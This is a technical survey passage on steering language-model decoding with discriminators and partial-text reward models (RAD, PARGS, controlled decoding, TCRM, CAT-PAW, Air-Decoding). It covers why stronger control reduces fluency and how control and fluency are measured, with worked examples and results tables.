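Part of the gain may come simply from disrupting greedy decoding, which tends to repeat itself. In one example, the unsteered model repeatedly generated a question about how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect. Even random disturbances could break such loops. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated ARGS as good as or better than greedy decoding on 64 per cent of 300 prompts, but only 54 per cent when the comparison was with ordinary random sampling. Since these figures include ties, ARGS may have had little or no advantage over sampling.

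### Three meanings of a prefix score

Training a discriminator on prefixes requires deciding what a prefix's score should measure. If each prefix inherits the label of the full text it came from, the score reflects how texts with that prefix were labeled in the training data. The score could instead be the average over the generator's completions of the prefix, or the score of the best completion still possible.

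A gap between whole-text labels and single-token choices can appear even in a very small set of texts. Suppose the prefix is "The film was", and the generator gives "slow" and "pleasant" a probability of 0.5 each. Each word has two possible endings.

| Text after "The film was" | Final score | Share among training texts with the same first word | Generator's probability after that word |
|---|---|---|---|
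| slow but superb | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| slow and dull | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| pleasant and clever | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pleasant but slight | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the decoder multiplies each word's probability by exp(2 × score), the three meanings lead to different choices.

| Meaning of the score | "slow" | "pleasant" | Steered probability of "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average label in the training texts | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
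| Average outcome under the generator | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Best possible completion | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.69 |

The two averages differ only because of the distribution gap, since reviewers and the generator finish the sentence differently. If the training texts came from the generator, both averages for "slow" would be 0.2, but the best completion would still score 1.0.

The better choice depends on whether the decoder keeps steering after this word. If it steers only this word, "pleasant" is the better start, with an average final score of 0.5 against 0.2 for "slow". If it keeps steering at the same strength, the chance of "but superb" after "slow" rises from 0.2 to 0.65, so "slow" leads to an average score of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for "pleasant".

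The whole-text target multiplies the generator's probability for each complete text by exp(2 × final score), which gives "slow" a probability of 0.45. None of the three meanings produces this number. The correct forecast averages exp(2 × score) over possible endings, as in Q♯, so a rare excellent ending counts for more than it does in a plain average.

### Letting prefixes inherit the label

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, trained a small GPT-2 to predict a text's label from every prefix. For a text of *l* tokens with label r̂ between 0 and 1, the training loss of their method, RAD, is

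loss = Σ t (r_t − r̂)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where r_t is the prediction after token *t* and the sum runs over all the tokens. In a four-token text, the four predictions carry 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the weight, so early errors, which are often unavoidable, cost less.

The inherited label is often wrong for a single prefix. "The food was lovely" may open a review that is otherwise negative, and training then treats the prefix as negative. Across many reviews with similar openings, however, predicting the average label minimises squared error, and that average is a reasonable forecast. For early prefixes, RAD's weights shift the average slightly towards the labels of short texts, because the second token carries 2/10 of the loss in a four-token text but only 2/210 in a 20-token one.

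Rashid and colleagues group RAD with ARGS as methods that learn only from full texts. But Theorem 1 does not apply to RAD, because RAD's loss includes a term for every prefix.

RAD steers the generator by adding β times the predicted reward to the logits of the most likely tokens. Its reward model reads from left to right, so it can reuse its stored calculations for the prefix and process only one new token for each candidate. Deng and Raffel estimate that decoding with RAD takes 3.4 times as much computation as decoding with a large GPT-2 alone, but only 3 per cent more than decoding with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model alone.

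RAD was trained on two million labelled comments and tested against toxicity with prompts and measures similar to those in the DExperts experiment. It balanced toxicity and perplexity better than PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, and matched methods that retrain the generator. It also did better than the other decoding methods on sentiment. These comparisons are between complete systems, so they don't show how much of the gain came from training on prefixes.

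The method of Rashid and colleagues, called PARGS, keeps pairs of answers but cuts both to the same length *i* before comparing them:

loss at length i = −log σ(r(first i tokens of the better answer) − r(first i tokens of the worse answer))

They prove in Lemma 2 that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive model, σ of the difference between two prefix scores is the probability that a text beginning with the first prefix beats a text beginning with the second in the preference data. In the film example, a text that begins with "slow" beats one that begins with "pleasant" whenever it ends in "but superb". This happens 60 per cent of the time in the training texts, so the score of "slow" should be about 0.41 higher than that of "pleasant".

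A single score per prefix can't always represent the probability that a text beginning with one prefix beats a text beginning with another. Texts that begin with A may usually beat those that begin with B, B's may usually beat C's, and C's may usually beat A's. No set of scores can match all three comparisons, however expressive the model is.

PARGS also gives up sampling from a single whole-text target. Rashid and colleagues prove that its next-token probabilities are proportional to the ratio of two different target distributions, one for texts of length *i* and one for texts of length *i* − 1. They accept this because computing the exact next-token probabilities for the whole-text target is infeasible.

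### Averaging over the generator's completions

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define a prefix's value V as the average final reward when the frozen generator completes it. At each step they look for next-token probabilities that maximize

λ × (expected gain in V) − (KL divergence from the generator's probabilities)

where λ is the control strength. They prove that there is exactly one solution, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), with V calculated after that token.

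"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" presents two ways to train the scorer. One, CD-FUDGE, learns from every prefix of the generator's own answers, as NADO does, but predicts a numerical reward instead of a pass or fail. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this noisy training still leads to a solution of the ideal problem, in which the true values are known.

CD-Q trains the scorer on an existing set of texts, without sampling new ones from the generator. For each prefix, the target is the average of the scorer's own estimates one token later, weighted by the generator's next-token probabilities. Only finished texts receive a real reward, and repeated updates pass that information back to earlier tokens. In the film example, the target after "slow" is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.0 = 0.2, even if nearly every text in the training set continues with "but superb", because the weights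 come from the generator and not from the training set.

### Scoring the best completion

A scorer can also learn the maximum score over a prefix's possible continuations instead of an average. A prefix then has the same score as its best one-token extension, and the same rule applies at each step until the text ends. The maximum doesn't depend on how likely the generator is to write any of the continuations, so in principle one scorer could work with many generators.

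The best-completion score ignores how likely the generator is to reach the best ending. If "slow but superb" had a probability of one in a million, the best-completion score of "slow" would still be 1.0. Some unlikely continuation can rescue almost any opening, as in "The meal was awful until the new chef arrived". With no limit on the continuations, nearly every prefix would get a high score, and the decoder would have little basis for choosing between them. The definition works best when rules restrict the possible endings, or when the decoder steers strongly enough to reach the good ones.

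### Experiments with partial-text reward models

Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with ARGS, CD-FUDGE, PPO, DPO and best-of-N. PPO and DPO use preferences to change the generator's parameters, while best-of-N ranked ten answers by reward. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts with a large GPT-2, responding in the helpfulness-and-harmlessness dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and following varied instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr. A full-text reward model, different from the one that steered PARGS, scored 100 outputs per task.

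| Method | Generator | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | frozen | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| CD-FUDGE | frozen | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | frozen | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | frozen | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | frozen | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of ten | frozen | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | retrained | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
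| PPO | retrained | 2.41 | – | – |

PARGS had the highest reward among the methods that produce one answer with a frozen generator. On summaries, it was significantly better than every method except PPO, but in dialogue it significantly outperformed only random sampling.

ARGS chooses tokens greedily, so comparing it with the greedy version of PARGS is the fairest test of training on prefixes. Greedy PARGS scored about 0.5 points higher than ARGS on summaries, 0.2 higher on UltraFeedback, and the same in dialogue. ARGS beat random sampling by 1.7 points on summaries, so the full-text reward model's prefix scores were again useful there.

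GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS on 73 per cent of summaries. In dialogue, it preferred PARGS in 49 per cent of comparisons and ARGS in 40 per cent. On UltraFeedback, it preferred PARGS in 42 per cent and ARGS in 35 per cent. Against DPO in dialogue, PARGS won only 27 per cent of comparisons and tied 14 per cent. People compared PARGS with ARGS on 20 UltraFeedback answers, preferring PARGS in nine cases and judging ten to be ties.

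The amount of training on partial texts also mattered. When there were as many partial texts as full texts in the original dataset, the average reward for summaries was 1.64, close to the result for ARGS. With 1.5 times as many partial texts, the average was 2.32, and adding more made little difference.

English-to-German translation gave a similar ranking. BLEU was 31.7 without steering, 29.4 with ARGS and 33.2 with greedy PARGS, but the reported margins of error, each over 3 points, are too wide to establish the order.

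Khanov and colleagues had obtained a more favourable result with full-text scores. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model achieved an average reward of 5.98 with ARGS, 5.88 with PPO and 5.65 with DPO. Training on prefixes is therefore not always necessary to match retraining, at least on the reward that ARGS and PPO both directly optimise.

The experiments also do not settle which meaning of a prefix score is best. CD-FUDGE did worse than ARGS on all three tasks, even though it averages over the generator's completions and so should have had the most suitable forecasts. But it learned from different texts with a different loss, so its poor results may reflect how well it was trained rather than what its scores mean.

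### Reward models that learn to forecast

Nikulkov's 2026 method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), adds two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss on finished answers. One is the squared difference between each token's score and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' scores. Training holds the later score fixed in both, so the penalties pull earlier scores towards later ones. In the ideal solution, each token's score is the expected final reward over continuations of that prefix in the training data.

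The table compares TCRM with a standard reward model and with ImplicitPRM, a method based on DPO. It gives the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the preferred answer.

| Base model | Standard: full / half | ImplicitPRM: full / half | TCRM: full / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 84.7 |
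| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |

TCRM's predictions from half an answer improved greatly, and its judgements of full answers were not noticeably worse. The gain was smaller on the helpfulness-and-harmlessness data, where preferences are harder to predict. Accuracy on half-answers there rose from 53 to 66 per cent, while both models scored about 72 per cent on full answers.

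ImplicitPRM shows that the form of the scorer matters as well as the labels. Its scorer learns only from preferences between full answers, but predicts well from half-finished ones. The score is the log of the ratio of a text's probability under a trained language model to its probability under a reference model. Each model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so the scores of all the complete texts determine the score of every prefix. A model of this kind cannot place its entire reward on the last token the way Theorem 1's counterexample does.

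In one example, Nikulkov asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and scored an answer that had 10 in place of 8. TCRM's score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed, while the standard model's scores fluctuated throughout.

TCRM's forecasts are still too cautious. Early scores were too low for answers that people preferred and too high for answers they rejected, as one would expect while the evidence is incomplete. But as the answers continued, high scores tended to rise further and low scores to fall further, so the earlier forecasts should have been more extreme.

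Nikulkov used TCRM to train language models with PPO rather than to steer a frozen one. A frozen TCRM served as both the reward model and the value model in PPO, which reduced peak memory use by 27 per cent.

Other work does use prefix scores in decoding. *SyRuP* (2026) trains a component to score how well each likely next token follows the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot. It adds this score to the generator's logit, along with a measure of how much the system prompt changes the generator's preference for the token. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses prefix rewards in sequential Monte Carlo, so the decoder can compare several drafts.

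### Choosing phrases instead of tokens

Developers can also narrow the gap by having the decoder choose between blocks of tokens instead of single tokens. In blockwise controlled decoding, the frozen generator writes several continuations of a fixed length, the scorer rates each one, and the decoder keeps the best before the generator writes the next block. In the film example, three-word blocks would let the scorer compare "slow but superb" with "slow and dull" instead of rating "slow" alone.

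Mudgal and colleagues report that choosing block by block reached the same reward as choosing among complete answers, with up to ten times fewer candidates. It also allows text to be shown to the user after each block. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar idea to correcting grammar, with a frozen generator that proposes single tokens or short spans and a reward model that scores the partial correction. The decoder can choose only from the phrases the generator proposes, so rare attributes may still need many candidates or steering within the phrase.

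## Why stronger control makes text less fluent

As the meal example showed, steering changes what the generator writes even when the discriminator's estimates are perfectly accurate. Some of that change is necessary to get the attribute at all, and the rest comes from inaccurate or excessive steering.

### The smallest change that gives the attribute

For an attribute a that a text either has or lacks, P(a) is the share of the generator's unaided texts that have it. Exact conditioning, the target in NADO's derivation, produces a distribution q by removing every text without the attribute and dividing the probability of every other text by P(a).

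The KL divergence of q from P is the average of log(q(x)/P(x)) over texts drawn from q. The ratio inside the logarithm is 1/P(a) for every one of those texts, so

KL(q‖P) = log(1/P(a)) = −log P(a)

If one text in a hundred has the attribute, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Over 20 tokens, that is 0.23 nats per token, equivalent to making each token 1.26 times as probable.

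The divergence from the original model can be uneven across decoding steps. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) calculates it for decoders that forbid invalid tokens, for example to enforce a fixed output format. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of Z at some step, that step adds −log Z to the divergence. A step where Z is 0.9 adds only 0.1 nats, but a step where Z is 0.01 adds 4.6, as much as the whole text in the example above.

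Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that −log P(a) is the minimum. For any distribution p that produces only texts with the attribute,

KL(p‖P) = KL(p‖q) − log P(a)

The term −log P(a) is the unavoidable distortion, and KL(p‖q) measures the rest. In the earlier example with "not bad" and "very good", 45 per cent of the generator's texts passed the checker, so the unavoidable distortion is 0.80 nats. Token-by-token decoding with the checker produced the two phrases equally often and moved the distribution by 1.26 nats, of which 0.46 were avoidable.

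Exact conditioning keeps the texts that have the attribute in their original proportions, so the change in distribution need not make the text less fluent. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a sentence saying that potatoes were first cultivated in South America is 100 times more likely under the model than one saying Africa. If both sentences satisfy the requirement, the first remains 100 times more likely after conditioning. Fluency should therefore fall only if the generator is worse at writing the required kind of text than its usual kind.

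A control method can distort text more than the constraint requires, even when every text satisfies it. Kim and colleagues required 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to contain "amazing", which appeared in only about one in 435 texts without control. When they prompted the model to use the word and discarded texts that lacked it, "amazing" clustered near the start. The texts were also more alike than texts drawn from the model's original distribution conditioned on containing the word, with an average similarity of 0.49 against 0.37.

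Some avoidable distortion will remain in practice. Kim and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no efficient token-by-token model can reproduce q exactly for certain generators and checkers. So no training method can give an efficient discriminator perfect forecasts for every attribute.

### What happens above strength 1

Raising the control strength can let a high discriminator score outweigh a very low generator probability. Suppose the text so far is "My dog died" and the desired attribute is positive sentiment. The generator gives "yesterday" a probability of 0.5 and "wonderful", which makes no sense there, a probability of 0.001. The discriminator scores them 0.1 and 0.99. "Wonderful" draws level when

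0.5 × 0.1^λ = 0.001 × 0.99^λ

which means 9.9^λ = 500, or a strength of about 2.7.

| Control strength | Chance of "wonderful" if the decoder picks one of the two |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 95% |

Each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of "wonderful" by 9.9. The word stays unlikely at first, then becomes very likely within a unit or two, so fluency can fall suddenly even when the developer raises the strength gradually. Both scores could be accurate forecasts, since a text that begins "My dog died yesterday" may well have only a 0.1 chance of turning out positive.

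High strength also magnifies the discriminator's errors. If two words should both score 0.5 but the discriminator gives one of them 0.6, that word's probability relative to the other is multiplied by 1.2 at strength 1. At strength 30, which GeDi uses for sentiment, the factor is about 240.

Diffusion models, which generate an image or text by removing noise or masks in steps, have a similar control called guidance. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves, in simplified cases, that guidance does not sample from the distribution it is meant to target, and that with any estimation error, strong enough guidance leads to outputs outside the range of the real data. For models that fill in masked tokens, *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that guidance departs from the target at every positive weight, though only slightly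 at a weight of 1. These models sample differently from a left-to-right generator, so the results are only an analogy for steering with discriminators.

*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) shows that fluency can collapse suddenly even without a discriminator. The method mixes a simple model of an author's word sequences into the generator's logits. With a style model of *Don Quixote*, perplexity under the original generator fell from 43 to 21 at a mixing weight of 0.1, but exceeded 1,500 at 0.8. With a style model of scientific preprints, perplexity was already above 6,000 at 0.15.

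### Steering where no suitable word fits

*Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) attributes the loss of fluency to steering at every position, including those where no word with the attribute fits. In one example, PPLM continued the prompt "The potato" while steering toward a military topic. At high control strength, it called the potato "one of the world's first war weapons" and soon degenerated into "it was war war for war". Without steering, the most likely tokens after "first" concerned food and farming, but steering made "war" the most likely.

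Their remedy, CAT-PAW, adds a regulator that changes the control strength at each token:

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁…xᵢ)^(λf)

The simpler version adds up the probabilities the generator gives to a list of attribute-related words at the current step, then divides the total by a preset threshold to get f. For FUDGE and positive sentiment, the threshold is 0.03. If the listed words have a total probability of 0.006 after "My dog died", f is 0.2 and a strength of 3 drops to 0.6. "Yesterday" then becomes about 126 times as likely as "wonderful". After "The food tastes", the total might be 0.09, which would raise the strength to 9, just under the cap of 10. The sentiment list includes negative words, so control also becomes stronger when "awful" is a likely next word.

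A second version replaces the word list with a small network that predicts how relevant the next token will be to the attribute. Its training labels come from automatically scoring words in product and business reviews.

With the regulator, PPLM generated text describing the potato as "one of the world's first major crops" and a food source for the British navy. The military word "navy" came after "British", where "army" and "navy" were already among the unsteered generator's ten most likely tokens.

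Gu and colleagues tested both versions on four steering methods, using a medium-sized GPT-2. For sentiment, they generated 50 texts at each steering strength from each of two negative openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". They fitted a straight line to perplexity against positivity, which is a classifier's average estimate of the probability that the text is positive. A slope of 72 means that perplexity rises by about 7 points for every 10 percentage points of positivity. The table also gives results at each system's best setting, including human ratings of fluency from 1 to 5.

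| Method | Slope: original | Slope: trained regulator | Slope: word list | Best positivity: original / word list | Fluency: original / word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 136.7 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 53.1% / 57.5% | 2.73 / 3.03 |
| GeDi | 82.2 | 60.5 | 36.5 | 55.2% / 60.5% | 2.88 / 2.92 |
| DExperts | 64.5 | 38.3 | 29.8 | 64.7% / 64.9% | 3.46 / 3.48 |
| FUDGE | 72.5 | 35.7 | 17.7 | 52.3% / 58.4% | 3.20 / 3.25 |

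The word list cut every slope by more than half, but people noticed a clear gain in fluency only for PPLM. Gu and colleagues suspect that the trained regulator did worse because its training labels were noisy. The gloomy openings also made the benefit look larger for FUDGE. With 15 more neutral openings, the word list reduced FUDGE's slope by only about a third, from 53.6 to 36.7.

A rough comparison suggests that most of PPLM's loss of fluency was avoidable. In the PPLM test, 27 per cent of unsteered texts were positive, so exact conditioning on positivity would produce a distribution that diverges from the unsteered model's by about 1.3 nats, or 0.03 per token over 50 tokens. If the texts stayed as varied as before, perplexity under the generator would rise by about 3 per cent. PPLM's perplexity rose by 66 per cent at its best setting, and only about half of the intended positivity appeared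 in the text. A different model measured PPLM's perplexity, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference between them is large.

The detoxification test supports the same conclusion. On two openings chosen to provoke abuse, unsteered text had an average toxicity score of 75 per cent and a perplexity of 19.6. DExperts lowered toxicity to 29 per cent but raised perplexity to 33.8. With the regulator, toxicity was 31 per cent and perplexity was only 20.8.

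The regulator lowered the slope for both PPLM and FUDGE on all six topics tested. This is weaker evidence, because success was measured by counting words from the same list the regulator used. The regulator also makes errors when a listed word has several meanings, such as "tank" or "company". Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no word list can capture an attribute such as a clickbait style. In a re-test of sentiment control, Lorandi and Belz found CAT-PAW less effective than PPLM, at 61 against 74 per cent.

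The granularity gap is the better explanation for the potato text. PPLM's topic scorer rewards a military word at the next token, whereas a forecast for the whole text would allow for a navy appearing later in the sentence, after "crops". When control is too strong, this preference for an immediate military word produces nonsense. A distribution gap cannot explain the text, because the scorer combines a word list with the generator's own probabilities and so has no training text that could differ from the generator's.

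### Attribute collapse

*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes "attribute collapse", a rapid fall in fluency once control strength passes a critical value. One collapsed text about a film consisted largely of the word "wasted". According to the paper, the collapse happens because the discriminator scores words that express the attribute far higher than the ordinary words that hold a sentence together.

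Their discriminator works like GeDi's, except that its positive and negative models are both the frozen GPT-2 with artificial tokens in front, learned from 5,000 film reviews of each kind. In their example, the text so far is "The painting". "Good" has probability 0.1 under the positive model and 0.01 under the negative one, so GeDi's basic formula gives it a score of 0.91. "Of" has probabilities of 0.03 and 0.05, which give a score of 0.38. Steering therefore multiplies the probability of "good" relative to "of" by 2.4 at strength 1 and by about 7,000 at strength 10, although "The painting good" is a poor start to a sentence.

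Air-Decoding replaces each model's probability *p* with −1/ln(*p*) before calculating the scores. For "good", 0.1 becomes 0.434 and 0.01 becomes 0.217, so its score falls to 0.67, while the score for "of" rises to 0.46. The score for "good" is still higher, but only by a factor of 1.45.

This remedy partly amounts to weaker steering. For these two words, a strength of 140 on the rebuilt scores has the same effect as a strength of 59 on the original ones. But it also shrinks the advantage of rare words more than that of common ones. Suppose "sublime" has a probability of 0.001 under the positive model and 0.0001 under the negative one. The ratio is ten to one, as for "good", so the original score is also 0.91, but the rebuilt score is only 0.57. A positive word that is unlikely at this point even under the positive model therefore gets little help, which may be why the text stays fluent. Zhong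 and colleagues say they have not established the fundamental reason their method works.

In a sentiment test over a range of strengths, the original and rebuilt scores both gave strong control. As strength increased, perplexity kept rising with the original scores but stayed within a stable range with the rebuilt ones. At high strength, about 10 per cent of the 200 most likely tokens after steering with rebuilt scores were also in the top 200 for both the generator and the discriminator, compared with 1 per cent with the original scores. The original scores therefore left few tokens that suited both the sentence and the attribute.

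Rebuilding the scores has limits. With fewer than 500 training reviews of each kind, perplexity still rose with strength. The text also became slightly less varied, with the share of distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.84 at strength 10 to 0.79 at strength 140. On toxicity, the original scores removed more toxic text than the rebuilt ones but reduced fluency more.

In the main sentiment test, people rated Air-Decoding's fluency 3.96 out of 5 and GeDi's 2.60, while an automatic classifier measured similar control for both. However, Zhong and colleagues ran GeDi at a strength of 160, more than five times the value in the original GeDi experiments. The comparison shows that GeDi's fluency can collapse at that strength, but provides little evidence of how GeDi performs at its usual strength.

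Attribute collapse can occur without either gap. The "My dog died" example shows the same sudden change with accurate forecasts, because repeated multiplication exaggerates any difference between scores. The gaps can bring the collapse on earlier by adding false differences. If "of" is more common in negative film reviews than in positive ones, a discriminator trained on them will penalise it in a sentence about a painting. Air-Decoding's discriminator and generator share the same frozen GPT-2, and the collapse still occurs without rebuilding, so the separation between the two models does not explain it.

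### Whether removing unlikely tokens is enough

Restricting the choice to the generator's most likely tokens does not fully prevent the loss of fluency. FUDGE considers only the top 200, and it still lost fluency as control increased in tests by Gu and colleagues. The regulator reduced the slope of this loss from 72.5 to 17.7 with the same 200 candidates, so most of the loss came from choices among those candidates.

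When the generator is confident, a top-200 cut still keeps many unlikely tokens. If "yesterday" has a probability of 0.5, the other 199 candidates average at most about 0.0025 each, and "wonderful" at 0.001 could easily be among them. At very high strength, the decoder picks whichever of the 200 tokens the discriminator scores highest, almost regardless of how the generator ranked them.

A stricter cut would exclude "wonderful". For example, however strong the control, the decoder could drop every token less than a hundredth as likely as the generator's top token at that step (here, any token with a probability below 0.005). But this limit might also exclude rare words that could turn a gloomy text positive. A cut also doesn't stop one poor choice from leading to another. Once the text contains "war war for", the generator itself may give another "war" a high probability.

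Cutting unlikely tokens should help most against attribute collapse, which brings in tokens that the generator gives very low probability. It helps less with badly timed steering, where several tokens are plausible and the discriminator scores the wrong one highest.

### Tests on newer models

Shin and colleagues also vary the strength at each token, but they use entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, instead of a word list. Their method raises the generator's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/(1 + entropy), which gives the generator more influence when its entropy is low. The discriminator's factor is adjusted similarly, using the entropy of its own scores. This should help preserve grammar, since the small dialogue model they measured had an average entropy of 3.0 at prepositions and 5.0 at adjectives. Entropy is an imperfect guide, though, because auxiliary verbs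 such as "is" had an entropy of 5.1.

To compare methods fairly, the researchers tuned each one until its grammar score matched that of unsteered text, then measured control. For emotions in everyday dialogue, varying the control strength by position raised FUDGE's accuracy from 77.0 to 81.0 per cent on the small model. They also tested a larger generator, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with Director, a method that builds the classifier into the language model. The gain was only 0.2 percentage points on the same dialogues, but 2.7 points on conversations about travel and bookings. Varying the strength can therefore help a larger model too, but how much depends on the task.

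Recent evidence also comes from activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a fixed direction and usually needs no discriminator during decoding. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a randomly chosen share of tokens instead of all of them. In its toxicity tests on Gemma 2-2B, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered. This fits the diagnosis by Gu and colleagues. But steering fewer tokens at the same strength also gives less control, so the result doesn't show that which tokens are steered matters independently of the total amount of steering.

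*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) cites an earlier finding that strong activation steering can harm a model's performance about as much as halving the computation used to train it.

The trade-off between control and fluency remains even with better predictions of whether the finished text will have the attribute. Weng and colleagues estimate that probability with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that approximates the generator and allows an exact sum over all continuations. Training the hidden Markov model on 10 million samples from Gemma-2B instead of 1 million improved detoxification, but increasing the control strength still lowered toxicity at the risk of higher perplexity.

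Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used four Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and tried to make each write about 60 concepts such as carrots or socks. A larger language model judged the results, and its fluency ratings agreed substantially with people's.

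On models without instruction training, when activation steering introduced the intended concept, it also made the text much less fluent, partly through repetition. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". On instruction-trained models, the text stayed fluent mainly because steering hardly worked. Prompting and fine-tuning introduced the concepts more reliably and with better fluency, so strong control over a topic does not have to make text less fluent. For removing toxicity, however, all three kinds of activation steering were more effective than prompting or fine-tuning.

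## What comparisons of control and text quality have found

Zhang and colleagues claimed that a separate discriminator makes control coarse and lowers text quality. Tests of this claim must measure both control and quality, but the usual measures can rank the worse system higher.

### Measuring control

Most researchers measure control by running a classifier on the finished texts and counting how many have the intended attribute. The result depends on which classifier they use. When Lorandi and Belz ran three classifiers on the same GeDi texts, the two trained on film reviews detected the intended sentiment in 95 and 98 per cent of them, but the one trained on business reviews detected it in only 81 per cent.

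The business-review classifier missed 27 per cent of the positive reviews in a labelled set, so it may have understated GeDi's success rate. The film-review classifiers may have overstated it, because GeDi's discriminator was also trained on film reviews. A classifier trained on similar text can make the same mistakes as the discriminator and so count failed outputs as successes.

The classifiers used to judge the output are often trained on the same data as the models that steer it. In the DExperts sentiment experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the experts on the same collection of film reviews used to train the judge. Shin and colleagues built separate judges for their dialogue experiments, but trained them on the same dialogues as the steering classifiers. Their judge of dialogue acts, such as asking a question or making a promise, classified about 81 per cent of test examples correctly.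 If it is equally accurate on generated text, even a perfect system would score only about 81 per cent.

Using several classifiers makes an evaluation less dependent on any one of them, but the ranking can still change with how their results are combined. GeDi ranked third for sentiment (91.2 per cent) when Lorandi and Belz averaged the three classifiers' scores, and first (97.4 per cent) when they took a vote of the classifiers on each text.

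### Measuring fluency

Perplexity comes from the probability that a scoring model gives to a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−ln P(text) / n)

Perplexity is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. If every token has probability 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Repetitive text can have low perplexity because repetition is predictable. In Lorandi and Belz's topic test, CTRL, a language model trained from scratch to follow topic labels, had the lowest perplexity, but only 4 per cent of the two-word sequences in its output were distinct, compared with 32 to 62 per cent for the other systems. CTRL's limit of 256 tokens, the highest of any system, also lowers that share, because longer texts tend to repeat more sequences.

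A few bad texts can greatly raise average perplexity. Liu and colleagues reported an average of 142 for PPLM when steering towards positive text, and traced it to occasional texts with extremely high scores. In a hypothetical set of 100 texts, 99 with a perplexity of 30 and one with 11,230 would average 142.

Perplexity also penalizes good text that uses rare words. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects for this by comparing each token's probability in context with its probability without context:

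SLOR = [ln P(text) − ln P₀(text)] / n

P₀(text) is the product of the tokens' probabilities without context, and a higher SLOR is better. If "lemur" has a probability of one in a million without context and one in a thousand in a sentence about Madagascar, it adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the sum. If "the" has a probability of 0.05 without context and 0.1 in the sentence, it adds only 0.7. "Lemur" therefore raises SLOR more, although "the" gives a lower perplexity because it is more probable in the sentence.

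The correction matters most for prompted models. On the sentiment task, Falcon 40B, prompted without examples, ranked eleventh of 13 entries by perplexity (1,911) but fifth by SLOR. The two measures ranked the systems that did not rely on prompting in almost the same order.

SLOR can still reward repetition. In "war war for war", the last "war" might have a probability of 0.5 in context and 0.0005 out of context, which would add as much to the score as "lemur" did. CTRL had the best SLOR and the best perplexity.

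Lorandi and Belz's SLOR values also look too high. A value of 13 means the typical token had a probability without context of at most one in 440,000. Drawing uniformly at random from either scoring model's vocabulary would give each token a higher probability than that, so these probabilities cannot reflect how often words really occur.

*CTRLEval* (2022) presents another automatic approach, which scores coherence, consistency and relevance to the attribute separately. It gives examples in which these scores agree with people's preferences.

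### Side effects of detoxification

Two 2021 studies show what can happen when a classifier's mistakes affect both the steering and the evaluation. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic: removing toxic documents from its training data, steering it with PPLM, and having it write up to four continuations and keeping one that a classifier rated harmless.

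Researchers generated 25 continuations for each harmless prompt and ran an automatic toxicity detector on them. Without any remedy, 44 per cent of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. PPLM reduced this to 25 per cent, choosing among finished texts reduced it to 5 per cent, and combining both with a third remedy reduced it to 1 per cent.

Human raters confirmed that toxicity fell, but they judged that after strong detoxification, most of the texts the detector scored as very likely toxic were false alarms. This is expected, because a larger share of a detector's alarms are false when real toxicity is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. About 91 per cent of its alarms are correct when 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, but fewer than half are correct when only ten are toxic.

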